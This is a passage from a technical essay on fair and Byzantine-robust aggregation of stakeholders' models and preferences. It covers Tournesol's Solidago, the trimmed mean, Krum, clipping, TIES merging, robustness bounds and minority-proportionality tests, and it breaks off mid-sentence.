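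The requirement is sufficient but not necessary, and Allouah and colleagues tested the algorithm with only 150 simulated voters and 300 alternatives. Once voters had scored enough alternatives, Mehestan recovered the true scores well, while a plain median and a median of scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1 both failed. When voters had scored very few alternatives, the rescaled median did better because Mehestan could compare too few pairs of voters. With malicious voters, Mehestan was much more accurate with L = 0.1 than with no cap. But all the honest voters shared the same underlying preferences, so the experiment tests whether the method resists sabotage and removes differences in how voters express those preferences. It doesn't test how the method treats people who actually disagree.

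### Scoring videos on Tournesol

Tournesol is a public platform whose users compare pairs of YouTube videos and say which one should be recommended more widely. Since September 2023, it has used the system described in *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) to combine their judgments. By the time of the paper, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons among more than 35,000 videos.

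Solidago first sets each user's weight. Users start out trusted if their email address is from a domain where fake accounts are hard to create, and users can vouch for one another. Other users also get some weight, but on each video the total weight given beyond users' trust scores cannot exceed 2 plus a tenth of the total trust of those who rated it. Judgments that users keep private count half as much. The system then fits scores to each user's comparisons and uses a version of Mehestan to put them on a common scale. The 100 most active users with sufficient trust set that scale, because most users have compared too few videos.

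Solidago combines the scores using a regularised 20% quantile, the level that a fifth of the weighted scores fall below, instead of a regularised median. A user who wants a lower score pulls the result four times as hard as one who wants a higher score. A video that half the community loves and half detests therefore scores poorly, while one that nearly everyone finds good scores well. This protects minorities who object to a video, but it helps a minority that values something most people dislike less than a median would.

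Tournesol sets L at 0.1 and converts the results to a scale from −100 to 100. In this last combining step, one fully trusted user can move an unrated video from 0 to at most about 10, and ten users together can move it to at most about 71. As with any regularised rule, the results depend on the default score, which here is zero. Most of the videos that people choose to rate are good, so giving the average rated video a score of zero would have scored unrated videos too high. The platform therefore shifts the scale until about 15% of rated videos score below zero.

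Hoang and colleagues tested the system on simulated users, measuring the correlation between its scores and the true ones. With a small L, the correlation stayed positive even when most users were untrustworthy, partly because of the trust scores. When most users were trustworthy, a larger L gave more accurate scores. The simulation defined untrustworthy users as those whose preferences were directly opposed to the average trustworthy user's. The test therefore measures how well the system overrides people who disagree, and it cannot distinguish an attack from a sincere minority that nobody has vouched for.

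## Trimming and discarding outlying models

Tournesol's rule limits how much each user can move a score, but it counts everyone. Other rules, designed to withstand Byzantine participants, leave some votes out. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that no update rule based on a linear combination of the submitted vectors tolerates even one Byzantine participant. The alternatives mostly judge a vector by its distance from the others, so they treat an honest stakeholder with unusual values the same as a hostile one.

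### The trimmed mean

The trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest values of each parameter and averages the remaining n − 2f. The organiser chooses f, ideally to match the number of Byzantine participants. In the running example, f = 0 gives the plain mean, f = 1 the trimmed mean of 3 and f = 2 the median. Because the rule trims each parameter separately, a stakeholder can lose their vote on one parameter and keep it on another.

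Trimming limits the gains from lying but doesn't remove them. With f = 1, the stakeholder at 6 can raise the outcome from 3 to 6 by reporting 15, since the rule drops 0 and 16 and averages 1, 2 and 15. No report can raise it above (1 + 2 + 16)/3 ≈ 6.3, whereas under the mean a high enough report could raise it without limit. By reporting 0, the stakeholder at 1 can lower the outcome to 2.67, and the one at 2 can lower it to 2.33. The stakeholders at 0 and 16 gain nothing by exaggerating, because the rule drops their reports anyway.

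Suppose reports must lie between 0 and 20 and everyone reports strategically. If the three lowest stakeholders report 0 and the highest reports 20, the stakeholder who wants 6 gets exactly that under the trimmed mean by reporting 18. Nobody can then do better by changing only their own report. The ordinary mean with the same limits has the same equilibrium outcome. But if the organiser raises the upper limit to 100, the stakeholder who wants 16 gets exactly 16 under the ordinary mean and gains nothing under the trimmed mean, which drops the highest report.

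### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum picks one whole model instead of combining several. For each submitted model, the server finds the n − f nearest models, counting the model itself, and adds up the squared distances to them. It then adopts the model with the smallest total. In the running example with f = 1, the totals are 41, 27, 21, 77 and 521, so the outcome is 2. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) uses a version that counts only the n − f − 2 nearest other models. That version picks 1, so the number of neighbors counted can change the outcome.

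Krum outputs a model that somebody trained, so averaging cannot damage it. If stakeholders submit their true peaks, the outcome is also Pareto efficient, because any change would harm the stakeholder whose model was chosen. However, everyone else has to accept all of that model's parameters.

Krum isn't strategyproof either. If the stakeholder at 0 reports −4, the total for the model at 1 becomes 51 and the total for the model at 2 becomes 53, so the outcome moves from 2 to 1. The false report lowers the centre of the group, which changes the outcome even though the model at −4 isn't selected.

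Multi-Krum averages the m models with the smallest totals. With m = 4 in the running example, it drops the value 16 and returns 2.25. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) write in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that practitioners clearly prefer it to Krum, although nobody had proved it robust before their paper.

### Centred clipping

Centred clipping keeps every vote but shortens the long ones. The server starts from a guess v, such as the previous round's model, and computes

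$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-v)\,\min\Big(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i-v\rVert}\Big)$$

where x_i is stakeholder i's vector and τ is the clipping radius. If a vector lies further than τ from the guess, the server moves it to distance τ in the same direction before averaging. With a guess of 0 and a radius of 4, the running example gives (0 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 4)/5 = 2.2. Repeating the step with the same radius leads to 3.25.

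Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, prove that repeated clipping is equivalent to minimising the Huber loss, which grows with the square of distance up to τ and linearly beyond it. Each stakeholder's pull therefore grows with distance up to τ and stays constant beyond it. This places clipping between the mean and the geometric median, and no stakeholder loses all influence.

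Wang and colleagues treat that remaining influence as a defect, since an attacker has it too. Their truncated-quadratic rule gives no influence to a vector beyond the radius. In their example, ten honest clients are scattered around (0, 0) and nine Byzantine ones are near (10, 10). Clipping settles at a point away from the honest mean, while their rule converges on it. This is a success for security, but if the nine were honest, the rule would have ignored 47% of the voters.

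The truncated rule's result can also depend on where it starts. In the running example with a fixed radius of 4, starting from the mean of 5 leads to 2.25, and the stakeholder at 16 has no influence. Starting from 16 leaves the outcome at 16, because the other four stakeholders are out of range.

### TIES merging

TIES merging also discards votes, although its designers were not thinking of attackers. *TIES-Merging* (2023) introduced it to stop fine-tuned models from interfering with one another when an engineer combines their skills. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) sets out the steps:

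1. Take each model's task vector and set its small entries to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the remaining changes across all models. The sign of the total is the elected sign.
3. Average only the changes that have the elected sign.
4. Multiply the result by a scaling coefficient and add it to the base model.

The election in step 2 weights each vote by the size of the change. Suppose the base model has the value 4 in the running example. The five stakeholders then want changes of −4, −3, −2, +2 and +12. Three of them want a decrease, but the total is +5, so the elected sign is plus. The rule then leaves out the three decreases, so they don't affect how far the parameter moves. With no trimming and a coefficient of 1, it averages +2 and +12 to get +7, and the merged value is 11. The plain mean would have been 5.

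A strategic stakeholder can exploit this. If the stakeholder at 0 reports −6 instead, the total becomes −1, the elected sign flips, and the merged value falls from 11 to −1, a drop twice as large as the change in the report.

The rule treats a stakeholder who wants no change as abstaining. If the base value is 0, the change from the stakeholder at 0 has no sign, so the rule averages the other four values and returns 6.25. If step 1 also removes the small changes of 1 and 2, the result is 11, although three of the five stakeholders wanted at most 2. This makes sense for skills, where a tiny change is probably noise, but when stakeholders disagree about values, it means that those who are content with the base model lose their vote.

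With two models, the larger change decides the election. In the version that *SimMerge* (2026) uses, if the two changes to a parameter have opposite signs, the one larger in magnitude is applied in full and the other is discarded, provided the larger exceeds a threshold. For example, a change of +0.31 would be chosen over one of −0.30, whereas averaging would nearly cancel them.

### What tolerating f attackers requires

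Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, give the definition of robustness that much later work uses. Suppose n stakeholders submit vectors x₁ to x_n and up to f of them may be Byzantine. An aggregation rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for every possible set of vectors and every group S of n − f stakeholders,

$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar x_S\rVert^2$$

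where x̄_S is the group's mean. If the group S is the honest one, the outcome must be close to its mean, and "close" is relative to how much its members differ. The condition covers every group of that size because the server doesn't know who is honest. A smaller κ is a stronger guarantee.

It follows from a proof by Allouah and colleagues that the definition can leave a minority with no influence on the outcome. Suppose n − f stakeholders submit 0 and f submit 1. Let S be the stakeholders who submit 0. Their mean is 0 and their values don't differ, so the right-hand side is zero and the outcome must be exactly 0.

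The argument holds whether or not the f stakeholders at 1 are attackers, because the rule receives the same list of numbers and so must return 0 in both cases. Any rule that tolerates f attackers therefore gives no weight to an honest minority of f that faces a unanimous majority. If seven organisations out of ten submit 0 and three submit 1, a rule that tolerates three attackers returns 0, whereas proportionality requires 0.3. No rule can be both proportional and tolerant of f attackers, even for f = 1.

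Bareilles and colleagues write that if n − f vectors agree, "any reasonable aggregation rule should output the common value." This requirement is reasonable when the vectors are noisy estimates of one true gradient, because a lone outlier is probably wrong, but it needs a separate defence when the vectors represent values.

The same example limits how good κ can be. Now take S to be the f stakeholders at 1 and n − 2f of those at 0. Their mean is f/(n − f), and their variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². The outcome is still 0, so the definition requires

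$$\Big(\frac{f}{n-f}\Big)^2\;\le\;\kappa\,\frac{f(n-2f)}{(n-f)^2}, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad \kappa\;\ge\;\frac{f}{n-2f}$$

With ten stakeholders, the smallest possible κ is 1/8 if one is an attacker, 3/4 if three are, and 2 if four are. No rule can tolerate five attackers, because either group of five could be the honest one.

Some rules come closer to this limit than others. With 100 stakeholders and f = 10, results from Allouah and colleagues and from Bareilles and colleagues put the smallest valid κ within these ranges:

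| Rule | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.125 | 0.84 |
| Multi-Krum (m = 90) | 0.50 | 2.62 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 1.00 | 5.06 |
| Krum | 1.20 | 6.56 |

The medians and Krum do badly because one attacker can switch the result from one side to the other when the models are evenly divided. Under the trimmed mean, the damage shrinks as f becomes a smaller share of the total number of models.

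Clipping meets the definition only if its radius depends on how much the honest stakeholders differ. If four stakeholders are at 0 and one is at 1, a fixed radius of 0.5 gives an outcome of 0.125, so the minority keeps some influence and the rule isn't robust in this sense. The theorem of Wang and colleagues instead sets the radius from the honest stakeholders' spread and the distance between the current guess and their mean. In this example, both would be zero once the guess reached 0, so the minority would have no influence.

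### The price of overestimating f

The organiser rarely knows how many participants are Byzantine. In *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) work out what happens when a rule is built for f̂ Byzantine participants but the true number is f.

Underestimating can be disastrous. If two attackers report a million and the trimmed mean drops only one report at each end, the other stays in the average. Overestimating has a smaller but certain cost. A rule built for f̂ attackers must return 0 when f̂ stakeholders submit 1 and the rest submit 0, and repeating the derivation with groups of n − f gives

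$$\kappa\;\ge\;\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}$$

Chen and colleagues prove that Krum combined with nearest-neighbour mixing comes within a factor of 84 of this bound. With 100 stakeholders, all honest, the minimum κ is 0.11 for a rule built to tolerate 10 attackers, 0.43 for 30 and 0.96 for 49.

Wang and colleagues report that their truncated rule stays robust even when it always assumes that about half the clients are Byzantine, which gives an engineer a good reason to set f̂, the assumed number of Byzantine clients, high. But f̂ is also the size of the largest honest minority that a unanimous majority can exclude completely. With 100 clients, raising f̂ from 10 to 49 as a precaution means that as many as 49 honest dissenters can have no influence on the result.

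Weighting stakeholders by their number of records complicates the choice, because the rule then has to tolerate faulty participants who hold a certain share of the data, instead of a certain number of faulty participants. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), a study of collaborating hospitals, notes this shift and adds that distance-based rules need a minimum number of honest neighbours, which a small group may not have.

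### When the majority is not unanimous

One can reply that the proof's case of a unanimous majority hardly ever arises, because separately fine-tuned models almost never agree exactly on a parameter. When the majority's members differ, the definition only requires the outcome to stay within √κ standard deviations of their mean.

The reply is correct, but the minority still has very little influence when the majority nearly agrees. Suppose seven of ten stakeholders are spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and three are at 1. The average of all ten is 0.3, but a rule with κ = 1 must return a value no higher than 0.1. The rule could return 0.3, giving the minority its full share, only if the majority's standard deviation were at least 0.3.

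An almost even split among participants doesn't necessarily help either. Karimireddy and colleagues consider an odd number of honest participants, split almost equally between −1 and 1. The mean is close to 0, but Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median all return −1 or 1. They then trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 20 honest participants and no attackers. Some digits were much rarer than others, and the participants held different digits. Averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, while Krum and the two medians reached 80% to 90%, which corresponds to learning only the two or three most common digits. The rare digits contributed little to overall accuracy, so the participants who held them lost more than the drop in accuracy suggests.

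Recent work on federated learning acknowledges the problem. *ProDiGy* (2025) explains that the more honest participants' data differ, the harder it is to tell hostile updates from honest ones. *LEAN* (2026) describes the median, the trimmed mean and Krum as brittle when data differ for legitimate reasons, which it calls a critical weakness. It avoids the issue by assuming that everyone is honest. *Giskard* (2026) tested a median with 100 parties, including 25 Byzantine attackers who had full knowledge of the honest updates. The median remained competitive with other robust rules when honest data differed moderately. The paper treats more severe differences as stress tests to find where the median fails, not as typical conditions, but the data of stakeholders with opposed values may well differ that severely.

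No aggregation rule can remove this difficulty entirely. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that if a fraction δ of participants may be Byzantine and the squared distance between honest gradients and their mean averages ζ², every algorithm has cases where the squared gradient norm of the honest participants' average loss stays at or above a constant times δζ². More training doesn't help, because the server lacks the information to distinguish an attack from an honest update that is the only record of an unusual group.

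Large models can avoid this problem if one model can satisfy every honest participant at once. The honest participants' gradients then all shrink towards zero as training approaches that model, and attackers begin to stand out. This is plausible when participants hold different kinds of images, since a large enough network can learn all of them. It fails for conflicting values, because a model of any size cannot satisfy two stakeholders who want opposite answers to the same question.

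### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

Two remedies mix the submitted vectors before applying the robust rule. Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, in which the server randomly divides the stakeholders into groups of s, averages each group's vectors, and applies the rule to the averages. These averages differ less from one another than the original vectors do, so the rule is less likely to favour one kind of stakeholder.

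In another example with ten stakeholders, three are at 1 and seven are at 0. The plain median is 0. If the stakeholders are paired at random, the three at 1 have a 2/3 chance of landing in different pairs. The pair averages are then 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and their median is 0.5. Otherwise the median is 0. The average outcome is 1/3, close to the proportional 0.3. Over thousands of training rounds the random differences should roughly average out, but in a single merge the minority gets either more than its share or nothing. Two stakeholders at 1 would always get nothing, since they can affect at most two of the five pairs.

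Bucketing helps the three dissenters by weakening the protection against three attackers. When a draw places the dissenters in separate buckets, three attackers in their place would control three of the five averages and could choose the outcome. Wang and colleagues note that pairing reduces the share of attackers a median can withstand from one half to one quarter in the worst case.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested pairing in the experiment without attackers and in another where five of 25 participants were Byzantine. The five all copied one honest participant's updates. This "mimic" attack amounts to registering several times with a genuine opinion, so no filter can recognise it from the updates alone. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

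| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, pairs | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |

Pairing recovered much of what the medians had lost, but no rule did noticeably better than the plain mean in either experiment. Clipping came close to the mean, probably because it never discards any model. The mean would have done far worse against attackers who sent huge vectors.

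Nearest-neighbour mixing, from Allouah and colleagues, is deterministic. The server replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest vectors, including itself, and then applies the robust rule. In the running example with f = 1, the first four stakeholders' vectors become 2.25 and the fifth becomes 6.25, so the median rises from 2 to 2.25. The stakeholder at 6 now has some influence on the result, but the one at 16 still has none.

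A minority affects the result only if it has more than f members. With ten stakeholders and f = 2, two stakeholders at 1 have no effect, because each stakeholder at 0 averages its eight nearest vectors, which are all 0. If three are at 1, each of the seven at 0 has to include one of them, so their mixed vectors become 1/8, and so does the median. The trimmed mean without mixing would give 1/6. In general, with m stakeholders at 1, mixing followed by a median gives (m − f)/(n − f) as long as m is more than f and less than half of n, which is the same as removing f members of the minority and averaging the rest.

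Mixing turns a robustness coefficient of κ into one of at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f), which is a large improvement when attackers are few. Wang and colleagues point out that the formula promises an improvement only if the Byzantine share is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is always less than one ninth. In practice, mixing helped well beyond that. Allouah and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 17 participants, four of them Byzantine, and very different data. They tried five attacks on each rule, and the lowest accuracy, in per cent, was:

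| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |

Without attackers, averaging reached 98% accuracy. Mixing gives large, consistent gains, but accuracy over all digits doesn't show whether the most unusual honest participants benefited. The ten-stakeholder example suggests that the smallest groups may not have.

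### When the plain mean is more robust

All these rules guard against participants who can send anything. Many participants can do much less, for example when they control only their data and the organiser controls the training software. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers who follow the training procedure but falsify the labels on their examples, as when a spam filter user marks spam as legitimate.

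Their analysis assumes that every honest participant's gradient lies within ξ of the honest mean and every attacker's lies within A of it. If a fraction δ of participants are attackers, they can shift the plain mean by at most δA, so the squared error that remains after long training is of order δ²A². For a robust rule, this error is of order ρ²ξ², where ρ measures how far the rule's output can be from the honest mean and is at least the smaller of δ/(1 − 2δ) and 1. Peng and colleagues also prove that no algorithm that treats participants anonymously can guarantee an error of lower order than δ² times the smaller of A² and ξ².

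When honest participants differ widely, A and ξ are of similar size, because a false label moves a gradient about as far as an unusual dataset does. The mean then matches the lower bound up to a constant. The errors, leaving out constants, compare as follows:

| Rule | Error | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | δ²ξ² | 0.01ξ² | 0.16ξ² |
| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016ξ² | 4ξ² |
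| Centred clipping | δξ² | 0.1ξ² | 0.4ξ² |

These are upper bounds, so the table alone doesn't prove that the mean does better in any particular case, but experiments by Peng and colleagues support it. They trained image classifiers with ten participants, one of whom falsified labels. When all participants had similar data, the robust rules generally did as well as the mean or better. When each participant held a single class of images, the mean was the most accurate rule under both kinds of false labelling tested, and the trimmed mean failed on the harder image task. They also varied how much the data differed and how many labels the attacker changed, and where the data differed most, the mean was the most accurate at every level of falsification. They recommend the mean when data differ widely enough or when the attackers' disturbance is no larger than the differences among honest participants.

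Stakeholders with conflicting values fit this description well, because a "false" label on a question of values may be sincere. If one stakeholder marks a refusal as the better answer and the others mark it as the worse, the gradient is the same whether the motive is sabotage or conviction. The mean gives it a weight of 1/n in both cases, so an honest dissenter and a saboteur each get one equal vote.

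The argument depends on A being limited. Peng and colleagues proved a limit for a simple classifier and measured bounded disturbances in their neural networks, but a participant who can multiply their gradients by a thousand has no such limit. An organiser who wants to rely on the mean therefore has to run the training software or cap the length of each update. Even then, attackers who can invent whole examples may do more damage than those who can only falsify labels. Bareilles and colleagues cite work suggesting that poisoned data can achieve much of what manipulated gradients can.

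## Testing whether a minority gets its share

Suppose 70% of stakeholders want one thing and 30% want another. Most people would agree that a fair rule gives the 30% something, but an organiser can measure what they get in several ways. The organiser can count the disputed decisions that the minority wins, measure how close the outcome comes to the one the minority most prefers, or check whether the minority would do better by leaving and using a different model. These tests can give different results for the same rule, so the organiser should decide which one matters before comparing rules.

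### Counting disputes

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examine the kind of averaging that produced the Moral Machine vector in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*. They divide the population into a majority and a minority, and assume that everyone in a group has the same unit-length preference vector. Real groups are less uniform, but the simplification isolates the effect of the averaging rule. A dispute is a choice between two options on which the groups disagree. A 30% minority gets a proportional share if the averaged vector ranks its preferred option higher in 30% of disputes.

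A voter with vector θ prefers option x to option y when θ·(x − y) is positive, that is, when x − y points within 90 degrees of θ. If the options come from a distribution with no favoured direction, x − y is equally likely to point in any direction. Two voters whose vectors are φ degrees apart disagree when x − y lies within 90 degrees of one vector but not the other. Those directions form two opposite wedges, each φ degrees wide, so the voters disagree on φ/180 of all pairs.

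The averaged vector lies between the two groups' vectors. If its angle from the majority's vector is ψ, it contradicts the majority on ψ/180 of all pairs, and it agrees with the minority on every one of them. The minority's share of disputes is therefore

$$\frac{\psi/180}{\varphi/180}=\frac{\psi}{\varphi},\qquad\text{where}\qquad \tan\psi=\frac{\alpha\sin\varphi}{1-\alpha+\alpha\cos\varphi}$$

and α is the minority's share of the population. For a 30% minority, the formula gives:

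| Angle between the groups | Decisions in dispute | Average's angle from the majority | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 8.9° | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 25.8% |
| 120° | 67% | 25.3° | 21.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 12.5% |
| 170° | 94% | 7.3° | 4.3% |
| 180° | 100% | 0° | 0% |

The minority's share shrinks as the groups move apart. Beyond about 115 degrees, further disagreement turns the average back towards the majority. When the groups are directly opposed, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the majority's vector, which is shorter but produces the same ranking.

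The calculation depends on all vectors having the same length. If the minority's vectors were 7/3 times as long as the majority's, the minority would win half the disputes at any angle below 180 degrees.

A coordinate-wise median does worse on this test. A majority that agrees always sets the median, so the minority wins nothing, even when everyone is truthful. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that the median removes the incentive to lie in this setting, but suggest that one might still consider it worse than the mean. The minority's total loss is specific to their model. If views within the majority varied more, the minority would have some effect on the median.

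### When both groups report strategically

Feffer and colleagues then treat the vote as a game. Each group can report any vector of length one and wants the average to point as close as possible to its own true direction.

The majority can always get exactly the direction it wants. Suppose a 30% minority has already reported. Its contribution to the average is an arrow of length 0.3, and the majority adds an arrow of length 0.7 from the tip. By varying its report, the majority can reach any point on a circle of radius 0.7 around that tip. The minority's arrow starts inside the circle, because 0.3 is less than 0.7, so a line from the start in any direction crosses the circle. The majority chooses the report that puts the average where the line in its preferred direction crosses the circle.

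The majority therefore wins every dispute in any equilibrium where each group settles on one report, because it would change its report if the average didn't point in the direction of its true vector. For example, let the true vectors be (1, 0) for the majority and (0, 1) for the minority. If both groups report honestly, the average is (0.7, 0.3) and the minority wins 26% of disputes. If the majority instead reports (0.904, −0.429), the average becomes (0.63, 0), which ranks everything as the majority does. The minority can't gain by changing its honest report, so this is an equilibrium in which only the majority lies.

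Such an equilibrium exists exactly when

$$\varphi<180^\circ-\arcsin\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

The arcsine is the largest angle by which the minority can turn the average away from what the majority reports. For a 30% minority it is about 25.4 degrees, so the groups must be less than 154.6 degrees apart. For a 45% minority, they must be less than about 125 degrees apart.

Past the limit, the groups are almost opposed. When the majority shifts its report away from the minority's pull, the report passes the point directly opposite the minority's true vector. The minority then does better by pulling from the other side, so the majority shifts its report the other way, and the reports never settle.

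The team argues informally that members of a group don't need to collude if each knows the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. This is a realistic worry for a few organisations that can inspect one another's models, but less so for a million participants.

### Averaging angles instead of vectors

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, propose a remedy called the angular mean. It is the direction that minimises the weighted sum of squared angles to the voters' vectors. With two groups, the quantity to minimise is

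$$(1-\alpha)\,\psi^2+\alpha\,(\varphi-\psi)^2$$

which is smallest at ψ = αφ. The minority's share of disputes, ψ/φ, is then exactly α. At 150 degrees, a 30% minority would win 30% of disputes instead of 12.5%.

Baharav and colleagues prove that, for any number of groups, the angular mean agrees with each group on at least as large a share of pairs as the group's share of the population, in the long run and when options have no favoured direction. This guarantee is much weaker than a guaranteed share of disputed pairs, because it also counts pairs on which everyone agrees. Two groups 90 degrees apart already agree on half of all pairs, so a 30% minority would get its guaranteed share even if the majority decided every pair. The ordinary mean also meets the standard for this minority at 120 degrees, where it agrees with the minority on 47% of pairs. It fails only when the groups are close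 to opposed, as at 150 degrees, where agreement is 27%.

The team compared rules on three sets of real preferences, including the Moral Machine data. Voters' vectors were similar enough that every rule easily met the standard. When the team selected subsets of voters who disagreed more, the angular mean was substantially more proportional than the ordinary mean and the geometric median. The harm that Feffer and colleagues describe is real but may be small when disagreements are mild. The test still matters when stakeholders are chosen because they disagree.

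The angular mean also has drawbacks. It has no direct formula, so software has to search for it, usually starting from the ordinary mean. A 30% minority at 90 degrees could raise its share of disputes from 30% to 57% by reporting a vector at 170 degrees, if the majority stayed honest. When the groups are directly opposed, with vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), one angular mean is (0.59, 0.81). This splits the disputes 70 to 30 by putting most of the weight on a second feature that neither group cares about, so the result is more like a weighted coin toss than a compromise.

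### Getting closer to the minority's peak

*Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2003) is more favorable to averaging. For votes on a single number, such as a budget share, it compares the outcome of the bounded mean when people vote strategically with the median, which is the outcome of majority voting.

When a minority's peaks are all above the overall median, averaging is defined as protecting that minority if switching from majority voting to averaging raises the outcome, but not beyond the median of the minority's own peaks. The upper limit was chosen for political reasons. If the outcome does not exceed that limit, at least half the minority gains from the switch, which undermines support for breaking away.

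Their main result is a sufficient condition. If votes run from 0 to c and the minority holds a share W of the weight, averaging protects it whenever

$$\text{median of all peaks}\;<\;cW\;<\;\text{median of the minority's peaks}$$

The middle term is the outcome if every member of the minority votes c and everyone else votes 0. The minority needs either a large weight or a majority outcome that is very unfavourable to it.

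In the running example, the stakeholders at 6 and 16 form a minority with a weight of 0.4, and the median is 2. When reports could go up to 100, the strategic outcome was 16. That is 10 away from the stakeholder at 6, while the median is only 4 away, so averaging protects only the more extreme member. The condition requires 0.4c to lie between 2 and 6, so the cap c must be between 5 and 15. With a cap of 14, both minority members report 14, the others report 0, and the outcome is 5.6, which is better than 2 for both. However, if all five stakeholders wanted 16, they could get only 14. Renault and Trannoy accept that this violates Pareto efficiency.

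Averaging can also hurt a minority. Suppose votes run from 0 to 1 and ten voters have peaks of 0.2 (four voters), 0.7 (three) and 0.9 (three). The median is 0.7. Under strategic averaging, the lowest four vote 0 and the other six vote 1, so the outcome is 0.6, which is further than the median from the three voters at 0.9. With equal weights and votes over the full range, averaging can only move the outcome from the median towards the middle of the range. A minority at one end therefore loses if the majority also leans towards that end.

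A minimum vote, or floor, can reverse the loss. In this example, a floor of 0.25 restores the outcome to 0.7, and a floor above about 0.57 raises it further. Majority voting would need a floor above 0.7 to help the same three voters. A lower floor restricts voters less, but it still overrides what some of them want.

Unequal weights can weaken the protection that averaging gives a minority. In some Canadian provinces, taxpayers choose whether their property tax supports Catholic or public schools, which amounts to a mean weighted by tax payments. Renault and Trannoy note that Catholics there were poorer than average, so this system might give their schools less than majority voting would.

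They also apply the condition to the European Union's dispute over regional aid in 1992. Five countries that stood to gain held about 41% of the votes in the Council. With a cap of 1% of the Union's GDP, the condition holds. The minority's capped weight is then 0.41% of GDP, close to the 0.4% that governments agreed on. The match is suggestive at best, because the authors had no firm basis for choosing 1% as the cap.

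### Why the two verdicts differ

In the most polarised case, 70% of voters are at one extreme and 30% are at the other. If the majority votes 0 and the minority votes 1 on a scale between them, the mean is 0.3, which gives the minority its exact share. But when the two groups vote on preference vectors that point in opposite directions, the minority wins no disputes.

Part of the difference comes from what people vote on. A budget share is itself the outcome, so every shift in the mean changes what people receive, whereas a preference vector is only used to compute later rankings, which depend on its direction, not its length.

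This also changes what voters can achieve by exaggerating. A polarised majority has no room to exaggerate on a bounded line, because voters at 0 who want a lower result cannot vote any lower. But a circle of directions has no end point, so the majority can always move its votes further around to cancel the minority's pull.

The papers also use different benchmarks. Feffer and colleagues compare the minority's share with its proportion of the population, whereas Renault and Trannoy compare averaging with majority voting. The 26% share that the minority gets from truthful reports at 90 degrees is below its 30% of the population but above the zero that a median would give it. In both papers, the mean does better than the median when two uniform groups report honestly.

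An organiser should therefore count disputes for a reward model that ranks options, and measure distance for a quantity that stakeholders care about directly, such as how often a model should refuse. A language model that samples its answers falls between the two, because the vector's length affects how strongly it favours one answer. Suppose the majority's model favours one answer by 99 to 1 and the minority's favours the other by the same odds. Averaging their logits with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 leaves odds of about 6.3 to 1, so the merged model gives the minority's answer 14% of the time, though it would never do so if it always gave its most likely answer.

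### Core stability

The test of leaving comes from cooperative game theory, where an outcome is in the core if no group could do better by breaking away. Chaudhury, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability*, adapt it to a shared model. They define stakeholder i's utility u_i(θ) as a constant M minus the model's loss on that stakeholder's data, with M slightly larger than the worst possible loss. A model θ is core-stable if there is no other model θ′ and no group S of the n stakeholders for which

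$$\frac{|S|}{n}\,u_i(\theta')\;\ge\;u_i(\theta)\quad\text{for every } i \text{ in } S$$

with a strict inequality for at least one member.

The factor |S|/n holds smaller groups to a higher standard. Three stakeholders out of ten have a valid complaint only if another model would give each of them at least 10/3 times their present utility. Without the factor, anyone who would do better under their own model could object, so no model could pass the test when stakeholders have different peaks. For a group of one, the definition guarantees that person at least 1/n of the highest utility any model could give them, and for the group of all stakeholders, it gives Pareto efficiency.

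In the running example, let outcomes range from 0 to 20, let loss be distance, and set M just above 20. The median of 2, the trimmed mean of 3 and the mean of 5 are all core-stable. An outcome of 16 is not, because it gives the three lowest stakeholders utilities of about 4, 5 and 6. An outcome of 1 would give them about 19, 20 and 19, and even three-fifths of each is far more than they get at 16. The test excludes the dictatorship that arose when the stakeholder at 16 held most of the weight, but it doesn't distinguish between the ordinary rules.

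If every utility function is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards, the model θ* with the largest product of utilities is core-stable. At that maximum, any other model θ′ satisfies

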